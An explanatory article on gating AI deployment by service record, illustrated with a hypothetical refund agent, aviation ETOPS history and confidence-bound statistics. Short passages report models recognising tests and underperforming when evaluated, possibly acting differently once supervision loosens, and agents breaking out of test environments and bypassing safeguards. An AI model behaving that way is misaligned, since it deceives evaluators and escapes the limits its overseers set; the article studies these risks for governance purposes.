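# Staged deployment of AI systems based on their service record

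## What a staged deployment gate is

Staged deployment based on a service record is a way of regulating an AI system. The system starts in a narrow, closely supervised job and moves to a wider or riskier one only after doing that job with few enough failures. A regulator, or a company acting as its own regulator, writes down beforehand how much use it will require, which failures it will count and how many it will accept. Aviation authorities already do this with ETOPS, the rules under which twin-engine airliners may fly routes more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. For AI, regulators have tried it only in a few narrow uses.

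### A refund agent in two stages

In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human input, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and pays the refund. At first, the retailer limits refunds by the agent to 20 dollars, and an employee checks every decision before payment. Later, the retailer wants to raise the limit to 500 dollars and have the employee check only one decision in fifty, after payment.

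Each of these arrangements is a *stage*, a scope of permitted use defined by who may use the system, for what purpose and where, how many copies may run, and under what supervision. The *gate* is the decision point between the two stages, where the agent must meet a written condition to pass. Whoever decides looks at the *service record*, the evidence from real use of the system, not from tests before release.

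Suppose the retailer's condition is that the agent completes at least 30,000 requests with no more than 5 incidents per 10,000. An *incident* is an event in service that counts under the scheme's written definition. Here it is any decision to pay a customer without a valid claim, pay the wrong amount, or refuse a customer with a valid claim. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which the retailer counts incidents, measured here in completed requests. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. If the agent completes 40,000 requests and the employee finds 12 incidents, the rate is 12/40,000, or 3 per 10,000, so the agent has met the condition.

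The retailer has to count what the agent decided before anyone corrected it. If it counted only wrong payments that left its account, the record from the 20-dollar stage would show almost no errors, because the employee catches them first. That record would reflect the combined performance of the agent and the employee, but the 500-dollar stage removes most of the employee's checks.

A higher payment limit also raises the possible loss. Three wrong payments in 10,000 requests cost at most 60 dollars under the lower limit and 1,500 under the higher one, so an incident rate that was acceptable before may no longer be. Lighter supervision also produces less evidence. If the employee checks one decision in fifty, another 40,000 requests yield 800 checks, which at the same incident rate would uncover about a quarter of an incident on average. The employee would probably find nothing even if the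 agent's incident rate had doubled.

A *version change* is the replacement of the model, or of the software and permissions around it. The retailer wrote its scheme for raising the payment limit at the gate. Swapping the model behind the agent, or giving the agent a new tool that edits customer accounts, is a version change. After either one, the 40,000 requests are the record of a system the retailer no longer runs.

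### Models, agents and frontier developers

The model inside such an agent would probably be a *general-purpose model*, one usable for many tasks, like those behind chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. A chess program can only play chess, but the model behind the refund agent can probably also write software and draft legal letters, and only the permissions around it keep it to refunds. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described the most capable AI as able to serve many purposes, with a full potential that is still unclear. Stages therefore cannot be based on a complete list of what such a model does, because no such list exists.

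Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act, so the refund agent's mistake is a payment rather than a wrong sentence that a person may or may not follow. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, for organisations that use agents, separates two things that a stage can limit. The agent's *action-space* is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The framework describes a scale of human involvement for autonomy. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At looser levels, a person approves only significant steps, or only critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, a person observes and perhaps audits afterwards.

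At a single gate, the refund agent moves from one end of that scale to the other and its payment limit rises twenty-five-fold. A careful regulator would probably separate the two changes, because if incidents rose after both were made at once, it would be hard to tell from the record which change was responsible.

*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, gives the term a legal definition, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes as covering entities that "trained or initiated the training" of frontier models. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says the law counts a model as frontier if it is designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 arithmetic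 operations, including later rounds of training. The retailer is not a frontier developer and would more likely rent a model from one. The retailer would then hold the service record, while the developer may decide when the model changes.

### Tests, timetables and gates

People often use "staged deployment" for arrangements that have little in common beyond caution.

A **test before release** puts the system through tasks that testers have chosen, while no customer depends on the result. Any sensible scheme would require one before the 20-dollar stage begins, but it produces no service record. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. Average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures the system's capability but doesn't show whether it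 is reliable in this sense.

A **gradual rollout on a timetable** widens real use step by step, at a pace set by the calendar or the product plan. The retailer might announce 20 dollars in March and 500 in June. It may learn a lot on the way, and someone may stop the rollout if things go badly, but the June increase doesn't require anyone to have reviewed the record.

An **evidence-based gate** opens only if the system's service has met a standard written down beforehand. When nobody knows how well the system is doing, a rollout on a timetable continues anyway, while a gate keeps the system at its current stage. If the retailer gets only 2,000 refund requests in a year, its agent stays at 20 dollars, however long the retailer has waited.

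The choice between waiting a fixed time and waiting for a condition to be met also comes up before release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a blog post by annawang (2026), proposes barring developers from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after they file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. annawang also lists the alternative of making developers wait until they meet some condition. A fixed wait guarantees time for testing but does not by itself guarantee that the results will be satisfactory.

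Real rollouts can have features of both a timetable and a gate. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI agents that write software. From October 2025, GovTech gave the agents only to its own employees, for use on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and barred the connectors through which an agent reaches outside tools. During that phase, it set up central logging, tested its safeguards by attacking them, and fixed faults in its network settings. It also found that people were approving too many small actions, so it let users run some commands in a sealed-off environment without approval each time. The next phase extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech learned from the agents' use in service, but the account gives no maximum incident rate for moving to the wider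 phase, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have kept the rollout in its first phase.

A gate can also have a firm condition that is unrelated to service. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI. Developers would adopt common limits, using measures such as how well a newly trained model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. This gate restricts the building of stronger models, and it opens when human oversight has progressed enough, regardless of how well earlier models served their users.

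### The parts of a scheme

Any scheme with evidence-based gates needs seven parts. The entries for the refund agent are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A ladder of stages | Up to 20 dollars with every decision checked, then up to 500 dollars with one in fifty checked |
| An event to count | A decision to pay without a valid claim, to pay the wrong amount or to refuse a valid claim, before any correction |
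| A measure of exposure | Completed refund requests |
| A threshold | At most 5 incidents per 10,000 requests, over at least 30,000 requests |
| A rule for changed systems | A new model starts again at 20 dollars; a reworded instruction gets a short review |
| A rule for withdrawal | Three wrong payments above 200 dollars in a month, found by checks or complaints, send the agent back to the 20-dollar stage |
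| Someone with authority to decide | A named manager whose pay does not depend on the savings from the agent |

The threshold has to be set before the data come in, because a retailer that has already seen 12 incidents can always choose a threshold that 12 incidents would meet. *SerenAI* (2026), a design for AI in regulated work, requires every gate in a release to have pass or fail criteria registered in advance, a documented analysis of failures and sign-off by an independent expert. It also does not allow a system to move from a trial to full use on overall accuracy alone.

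Meeting the threshold should not open the gate automatically. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates three records: the test result with its counts, the assessment of how good the evidence is, and the decision to deploy. The same separation suits a service record, where "3 per 10,000" is the result. How much the retailer can learn from it about 500-dollar refunds is a matter of judgement, since a fraudster who wouldn't bother to cheat for 20 dollars may well cheat for 500. A person with the authority to refuse must then make the decision and sign it.

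Published proposals differ in how strictly they treat changed systems. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk: refined instructions may pass with a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes control software for AI agents, ties each piece of evidence to a named component and revision and does not let it transfer to another. The assurance company DNV leaves the matter more open. In *AssuranceOps*, it says operators should be able to answer which changes require fresh verification and which evidence they can reuse. The no-transfer rule is the safest in theory, but under it no agent would ever reach the gate if the developer replaced its model every few months and the retailer needed a year to collect 30,000 requests.

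Withdrawal needs its own rule because a system with a good record can later perform badly. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes a set of standings for an AI system, among them deployable, conditional, restricted and blocked. A system can move down when its performance degrades and back up after repair and reassessment. Without such a rule, the manager who opened the gate would have to improvise when something went wrong, with customers waiting and the savings already budgeted.

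### Why evidence from use is worth the trouble

One reason to deploy AI systems in stages is that they can behave differently in the world than in tests before release, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap." Testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so they cannot write a test for every failure. Benchmark scores can also hide differences that matter to users. In one experiment cited in the Bengio report, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A medical study cited in the same report found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had scored well on benchmarks.

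AI developers face a further difficulty that engine makers do not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some models have performed below their ability when evaluated. More testing of the same kind does not remove the doubt this casts on test results. Real use can reduce that doubt, although a model that recognises close supervision might behave differently once the gate loosens supervision, as it is designed to do.

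Interest in staged deployment is spreading to health regulation. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* that a national commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator has recommended "staged authorisation" for new AI medical devices. The scheme is modelled on the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars. A manufacturer would first receive a provisional licence, and would get full approval only after proving that the device is safe in real use.

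But harm also happens during use. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed. A stage limits the harm that can occur while the evidence is gathered. While the refund agent is on probation, no single mistake can cost the retailer more than 20 dollars.

That is true only if the system stays within the limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. If an agent can do that, the official size of the stage is a poor guide to how much damage the agent could do while building its service record.

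## How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Each ETOPS stage limits the *diversion time*, which is the number of minutes an aircraft would need to fly on one engine from any point on its route to the nearest adequate airport. With a 60-minute limit, a twin-engine aircraft crossing the Atlantic has to fly further north, towards Greenland and Iceland, to stay near land. With 120 minutes, it can take a more direct route and burn less fuel. Between 1953 and the 2010s, regulators raised the longest permitted diversion time from 60 minutes to more than six hours.

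### From 60 minutes to six hours

US regulators first required airliners to stay near airports because piston engines often failed. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the limit to 1936, when an airline flying twin-engine aircraft had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, reports that by 1945 aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed. In 1953, regulators set the limit at 60 minutes at the speed the aircraft could maintain with one engine stopped. According to DeSantis, piston engines at the time failed about once every 4,000 hours. That is 0.25 failures per 1,000 hours, five times the highest rate that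 regulators later accepted for ETOPS.

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines and failed much less often. In 1964, the FAA freed three-engine jets from the 60-minute rule, partly because turbine engines in general had proved dependable, but it kept the rule for twins.

The FAA first allowed twin-engine jets to fly farther from an airport in 1977. Eastern Airlines had agreed to buy the Airbus A300, a large twin, and asked for a limit of 75 minutes' flying time so that it could use the aircraft on more routes. The FAA agreed for the Caribbean, and Eastern flew the A300 from New York to San Juan. DeSantis attributes the decision to the region's many airports, reliable communications and mostly stable weather. The FAA evaluated the area, the aircraft and the airlines but set no maximum rate of engine failure.

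In 1980, Boeing asked the FAA to allow twin-engine airliners on longer routes. Lynn Helms, who ran the agency, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before twins flew long routes over water. Helms worried less about the engines themselves than about the systems they power. If one engine stopped, the other would have to supply electricity, hydraulic pressure and de-icing as well as thrust. Boeing offered fire suppression in the cargo holds of its new 767 and extra sources of electrical power, and Helms had reportedly changed his mind by the time he left office in January 1984.

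On February 1, 1985, TWA flew a 767 from Boston to Paris with permission for a 75-minute diversion time and eleven FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings. The route was only 76 nautical miles shorter than the one the 60-minute rule allowed. But the 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine airliner that usually flew the route, so airlines had a strong reason to seek more such routes. In June 1985, the FAA published a procedure for approving diversion times of up to 120 minutes.

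The early record was mixed. According to DeSantis, airlines reported 25 events in 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986, and 21 of those flights turned back or diverted. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months. In three cases, crews had to shut down an engine because maintenance errors had left it short of oil.

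A 1987 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study commissioned by the FAA also criticised how the agency assessed risk. The study found no clear statement of the method. It noted that the 120-minute limit assumed still air, that a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, and that manufacturers had designed the cargo fire suppression to last little longer than 120 minutes. The FAA at first resisted the pilots' union's request for the study, but released it in April 1988.

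In December 1988, the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes, which opened routes such as US mainland to Hawaii. American Airlines received the first 180-minute approval in April 1989. That December, its 767-200s had a rate of 0.019 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, just under the new limit of 0.02, and its 767-300s had had no shutdowns.

In 2000, the FAA extended the 180-minute limit by 15%, to 207 minutes. Airlines could use the extra time only in the North Pacific, and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a route within the normal limit.

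Until 2007, the FAA ran ETOPS through guidance and special permissions. Its final rule (FAA, 2007) made the programme part of federal regulation and allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. The rule also applied many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on similarly remote routes, because a fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to divert. Air New Zealand was the first airline to use a 240-minute approval, on flights between Los Angeles and Auckland. According to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, the Airbus A350 is rated for 370 minutes.

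An aircraft's rating sets the longest diversion time that an airline could be allowed to use, but the airline also needs its own approval. The FAA ties most approvals beyond 180 minutes to a particular region, so that airlines do not plan longer diversions than a route needs.

### Approving the aircraft and its engines

Under ETOPS, the manufacturer seeks approval for a combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline seeks a separate approval for its own operation. A 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines and a 767 with General Electric engines are different combinations, so each needs its own record. By mid-1984, the Pratt & Whitney version had accumulated 276,920 hours, more than the 250,000 the FAA wanted, while the General Electric version had accumulated 191,400.

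The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can survive a long diversion. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. The manufacturer must also show, through safety analyses, that expected failures would not prevent a safe landing.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the legal text for this approval, also requires a service record of at least 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet. The FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer offers other evidence, including experience with a different aircraft, but a significant share of the hours must come from the candidate aircraft itself. Manufacturers can also win approval through extra design work and testing instead of a long service record, an option the FAA first allowed for the Boeing 777.

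The world fleet includes every aircraft with that combination, even those that never fly far from an airport, so a manufacturer can collect most of the hours on ordinary routes. A hundred twins flying ten hours a day would reach 250,000 engine-hours in about four months, while ten would take almost three and a half years.

Evidence from short routes helps predict safety on longer ones because an engine works in much the same way on both. A bearing that fails half an hour from Chicago could just as well have failed over the Pacific, where the consequences would have been worse. An AI agent's record with 20-dollar refunds is a weaker guide to how it will handle 500-dollar refunds, since larger refunds may attract more fraud.

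The FAA counts *in-flight shutdowns*, in which an engine stops, or the crew shuts it down, while the aircraft is airborne. Each month, it divides the shutdowns over the past 12 months by the engine-hours over the same period. Boeing suggested counting only the hours that engines spend in flight, but the FAA kept counting all engine-hours because the industry was already tracking them when ETOPS began.

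The table combines the FAA's limits for aircraft and engines with the experience required of airlines. The figures for the longest routes come from Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), a guide for airlines.

| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with planned repairs if the rate is above 0.02 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine |
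| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 | A current 180-minute approval |
| Beyond 180 minutes elsewhere | 0.01 | For more than 240 minutes, 24 months, at least 12 of them at 240 |

If a fleet flew 250,000 engine-hours in a year, the three limits would allow it 12, 5 and 2 shutdowns. The FAA can make exceptions, for example when a fleet is so small that one shutdown distorts the rate.

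Before approval, the manufacturer also flies a test diversion with one engine stopped and other important systems failing. Even then, the flight manual must state that the finding "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS."

### Approving the airline

A well-designed engine can still fail if a mechanic makes a mistake. In one early ETOPS shutdown, mechanics had not tightened an accessory on a gearbox, and the oil leaked out. The second approval therefore covers how the airline maintains and flies the aircraft.

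An airline normally has to operate the airframe-engine combination for 12 consecutive months before it can fly 120-minute routes, and then fly those routes for another 12 months before moving to 180 minutes. The FAA can shorten these periods or accept equivalent experience, but the airline must still complete at least one validation flight. It also has to show that it can keep its engine shutdown rate within the limit for the world fleet.

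Boeing lists 14 points that an airline must add to its normal maintenance programme. They include doing a special check before each ETOPS flight, tracking oil consumption, and verifying that a repair has fixed the fault. Another point limits doing the same work on both engines during one visit, because a mechanic who makes a mistake on one may repeat it on the other. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, cites a three-engine Eastern Airlines aircraft that nearly lost all its engines after mechanics wrongly installed a part that detects metal chips. An airline must get approval before changing its ETOPS maintenance or training procedures.

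Each flight must also meet its own requirements. Dispatchers must plan a route within the approved diversion time, check the weather at the airports along it, and load enough fuel for the worst case. An airline with permission to fly 180-minute routes therefore cannot use it when fog has closed the only airport within range.

A single airline's shutdown rate can be misleading. The FAA gives the example of ten twin-engine aircraft that together accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives that fleet a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 hours, above a limit of 0.01, and the shutdown counts toward the rate for a full year. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, it would barely change the rate. The FAA therefore looks at what caused the shutdown, and does not withdraw an airline's approval solely because its rate is high. It can also require changes after one serious event at an airline whose rate is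 within the limit.

For the refund agent, the model's developer would apply for the first approval and the retailer for the second. A reliable model could still pay false claims if the retailer gave it an outdated refund policy, and the developer's worldwide record would not show that. As with a small airline, a few incidents could push a small retailer's rate over the limit for months.

### The duty to find and fix the cause

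The manufacturer must report more than its shutdown rate. It has to list every in-flight shutdown in the world fleet, except those planned for pilot training, and for each one give the engine's serial number and history, the weather, the phase of flight and the cause. It must also list some events that the rate leaves out, such as unplanned shutdowns on the ground and engines that kept running but did not give the thrust the crew wanted.

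For each cause, the manufacturer must then provide a corrective action that it has shown to be effective. The FAA allows exceptions where the manufacturer cannot determine the cause or no repair is technically feasible. It also waives the requirement if the fleet's shutdown rate is at or below 0.02 for approvals up to 180 minutes, or 0.01 for longer ones.

The corrective actions go into a document called the CMP, for *configuration, maintenance and procedures*. It lists the parts, inspections, operating procedures and component life limits that make the aircraft suitable for ETOPS. The approval applies only to aircraft that meet this standard, so an airline that has not installed a required part cannot rely on the good record of aircraft that have it.

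To get approval for 120-minute routes, a manufacturer may have to plan repairs even if its combination is already within the limit. Suppose a combination has a rate of 0.04. The limit is 0.05, but the FAA will approve the combination only if the manufacturer lists repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02, the limit for 180-minute routes. After a year of 120-minute service, the combination becomes eligible for 180 minutes. The FAA can then see from the service record whether the repairs worked, and if they fell short, the manufacturer has to add more.

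The FAA first used a different arrangement. It states that it approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard for engine reliability, although DeSantis places the 0.05 limit in the draft guidance of 1984. Under what it called a "fix all problems" approach, the FAA reviewed each fleet regularly and added new repairs to the CMP as faults appeared. Airlines objected that they had to keep upgrading aircraft the FAA had already approved and had no say in the changes.

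The guidance of December 1988 added the numerical standard. In April 1990, FAA managers decided to add requirements to an approved CMP only if the combination was missing its reliability target or some other unsafe condition arose. They would add them through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order. The threshold gave the FAA a way to tell when a fleet needed more work, and it gave airlines a point at which compulsory upgrades would stop, which a duty to repair everything lacked. If the threshold had been the only requirement, however, a manufacturer could have waited for a year that happened to have few failures and left the faults in place.

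After approval, airlines must investigate every engine shutdown and report what they are doing to prevent another. The manufacturers monitor the world fleet and send airlines instructions to keep its shutdown rate within the limit. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will bring it down, and can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

This part of ETOPS would be hard to copy for AI. Mechanics can take an engine apart, and many of the faults they find are ordinary. Pratt & Whitney encouraged airlines to look for frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts, all of which had caused shutdowns on ETOPS aircraft. The developer of a refund agent may know that the agent paid a false claim but be unable to find the reason inside the model. If regulators copied the exception for unknown causes, it might excuse a large share of AI incidents. Retraining the model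 to remove a fault would also be a version change, which could put the earlier service record in doubt.

### Results, and how much ETOPS caused

Airlines flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA reports that the engine shutdown rate fell over the same period to less than half its 1980s level. Before ETOPS, the agency had thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. By 2007, rates were 0.01 or lower.

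Engines still shut down in flight. Defense Daily, a trade publication, calculated that a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours would mean one in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, or roughly one a week at 1,000 flights a day. ETOPS is meant to make shutdowns survivable as well as rare. In March 2003, the crew of a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific after a bearing failed. The aircraft flew for 177 minutes on the other engine and landed safely in Hawaii.

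DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. This conclusion doesn't cover accidents with other causes, such as the 2009 crash of an Air France A330 in the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. DeSantis attributes that crash to a failed airspeed sensor and pilot error.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement in engines came from ETOPS. The FAA believes the programme contributed greatly to the reliability of engines on twins and had some effect on engines on larger aircraft. In its account, manufacturers redesigned parts and improved maintenance to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits, and other aircraft benefited from the same work. But the FAA was assessing its own programme, and it had no comparable group of engines developed without ETOPS.

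Jet engines had also been improving for decades. In 1958, the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 the interval was 8,000. Airlines asked for longer routes because the new twins of the early 1980s were already reliable, so some of the later progress would probably have come anyway.

Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent in-flight shutdowns, whether or not a regulator was counting them. At a 1991 seminar, airline representatives put the average cost of one shutdown at $850,000. That was more than an airline's average annual profit per aircraft, which an industry study estimated at about $639,000.

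Yet some airlines seem to have discovered these savings only because ETOPS made them change their maintenance. United Airlines applied ETOPS practices to its four-engine 747s, which were exempt, and a paper presented on its behalf in 1991 reported that shutdowns fell greatly. This is DeSantis's best evidence for an effect of ETOPS itself, because United changed how it maintained a type of aircraft it was already flying. But the paper is one airline's account of its own success, and other improvements may have helped.

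ETOPS also gave engine makers a reason to build up a good service record quickly, because they could lose orders if they qualified late. The Australian airline Qantas chose General Electric engines over a Pratt & Whitney model that did not yet have enough service hours for ETOPS, because it did not want to wait another year. ETOPS probably sped up an improvement that was already under way, but the evidence does not show how much of the halving it caused.

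### Should the limit tighten with distance?

When the FAA was writing the 2007 rule, European regulators disagreed with it about the engine shutdown limit for routes beyond 180 minutes. The FAA wanted a single limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, however long the diversion. The Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated aviation rules in Europe, used a sliding limit that fell from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The JAA and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority objected that the FAA's figure had no connection to the diversion time it was supposed to make safe.

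The longer an aircraft flies on one engine, the more time that engine has to fail, so it makes sense to require more reliable engines on longer routes. In the FAA's risk model, risk also rises with distance, and with the square of the engine failure rate, so halving the rate offsets a fourfold increase in the average diversion distance. The two sides therefore agreed that risk rises with distance but disagreed about what rule should follow from it.

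The FAA wanted engines to be so reliable that they no longer determined how far an aircraft could go. Once a combination's engine shutdown rate had fallen to 0.01, the manufacturer could apply for a longer diversion time without another review of its engine record. Some other system, such as cargo fire suppression, would then set the limit. A single threshold is simpler to administer, but outside the North Pacific exception, an aircraft with a rate of 0.012 normally cannot go beyond 180 minutes, while the European curve would have allowed it some additional time. The curve also gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving engine reliability to qualify for longer diversion times between three and ten hours.

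The Europeans were stricter than the FAA on the 207-minute approval. They wanted a rate of 0.01 because the diversion was longer than 180 minutes. The FAA kept 0.02 because airlines could use the extra 27 minutes only as an exception, and it still considered the operation fundamentally a 180-minute one.

Some evidence supports the FAA's view that engines were no longer the main constraint. Defense Daily, citing the working group whose report led to the rule, says only about one diversion in four results from an engine problem. Half have non-technical causes, such as a sick passenger, and the rest involve other systems. But this also means the shutdown rate is a poor guide to most of the reasons an aircraft might need to divert. Defense Daily also pointed out that a crew can throttle a troubled engine back to idle instead of shutting it down, in which case the rate doesn't include the event.

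A low rate of engine shutdowns does not protect an aircraft from a fault that stops both engines at once. In August 2001, a fuel leak caused an Air Transat A330 to lose all power over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores. To address such cases, the 2007 rule requires the aircraft to warn the crew when it no longer has enough fuel to reach its destination but can still divert safely. The FAA exempted existing twin-engine designs seeking approval for up to 180 minutes.

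## How much safe service a stage must show

If a system has run n times without an incident, a regulator can be 95% confident that its incident rate is below about 3/n. A record of practical length can therefore rule out frequent failures, but ruling out very rare ones takes far more use than most systems could accumulate before a gate. ETOPS avoids this problem by counting shutdowns of one engine, which are common enough to measure, instead of waiting for aircraft to lose both. A regulator can also accept weaker evidence and approve only a limited amount of further use at a time.

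### The upper limit from a clean record

If the refund agent has a true incident rate of p per request, the chance that it completes n requests without an incident is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so an agent with a rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of completing n requests without an incident. When an agent has done so, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on its incident rate. After 30,000 requests without an incident, the bound is 1 per 10,000.

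Each incident raises the bound, to about 4.7/n with one incident and 19.4/n with twelve. For the agent that passed the retailer's gate, with 12 incidents in 40,000 requests, the bound is 4.9 per 10,000, just below the threshold of 5. But the retailer's rule uses only the observed rate. It would also accept 15 incidents in 30,000 requests, and an agent with a true rate of 7 per 10,000 has about one chance in nine of having 15 or fewer incidents in that many requests. A stricter rule would require the bound to be below 5 per 10,000.

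The clean use needed grows quickly as the claim becomes more ambitious.

| Claim | Clean use needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 incident per 10,000 refund requests | 30,000 requests |
| At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | 150,000 engine-hours |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours |

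The figure for road deaths is roughly the rate for US drivers. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) takes the 275 million miles from a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock. A hundred driverless cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need more than 27 years to drive that far.

A fleet would also need to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as the average US driver has only a 5% chance, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

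### Small fleets

With little exposure, luck can decide the result. A single shutdown puts the FAA's ten-aircraft airline over the limit of 0.01 for a year. If its engines were exactly at the limit, the airline would have a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in its 73,000 engine-hours a year. If its engines shut down at twice the limit, it would still have a 23% chance of a year with none.

An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay within the limit. If its engines shut down at twice the allowed rate, it would have only about a 2% chance of staying within the limit. The rule is therefore a fairly reliable test for this airline, although its result for the other airline is close to chance.

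The FAA lists statistical chance among the reasons an airline's rate might be high. It also sets the rate that triggers a full review of an airline's ETOPS programme somewhat above the limit for the world fleet. A regulator of AI could make the same allowance for a small user, but it would have to get its evidence of reliability from a larger group of users.

### Why use alone cannot show very low rates

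Aviation regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has several systems that could cause one.

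In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would wait 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

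Fixing faults as they appear does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find and removing them improves the system less.

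Littlewood and Strigini also considered an assessor whose only reason to trust a system is a clean test. In their model, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. An even chance of a billion clean hours would require observing a billion first. Anyone who claims more must have other evidence, such as a simple design or a convincing proof.

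AI systems can accumulate service hours faster than aircraft, because a developer can run far more copies of a model than there are aircraft. A million copies running continuously would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini accept that wide use can provide enough evidence of a product's reliability. They mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But a regulator would have to permit a million copies before it had the evidence that running that many was safe. The developer might also replace the model before the 14 months were over.

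Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from over a million years to about 16 months. But testers must also know whether each answer is right. Checking the answer to a refund request might take an employee several minutes, which removes most of the gain.

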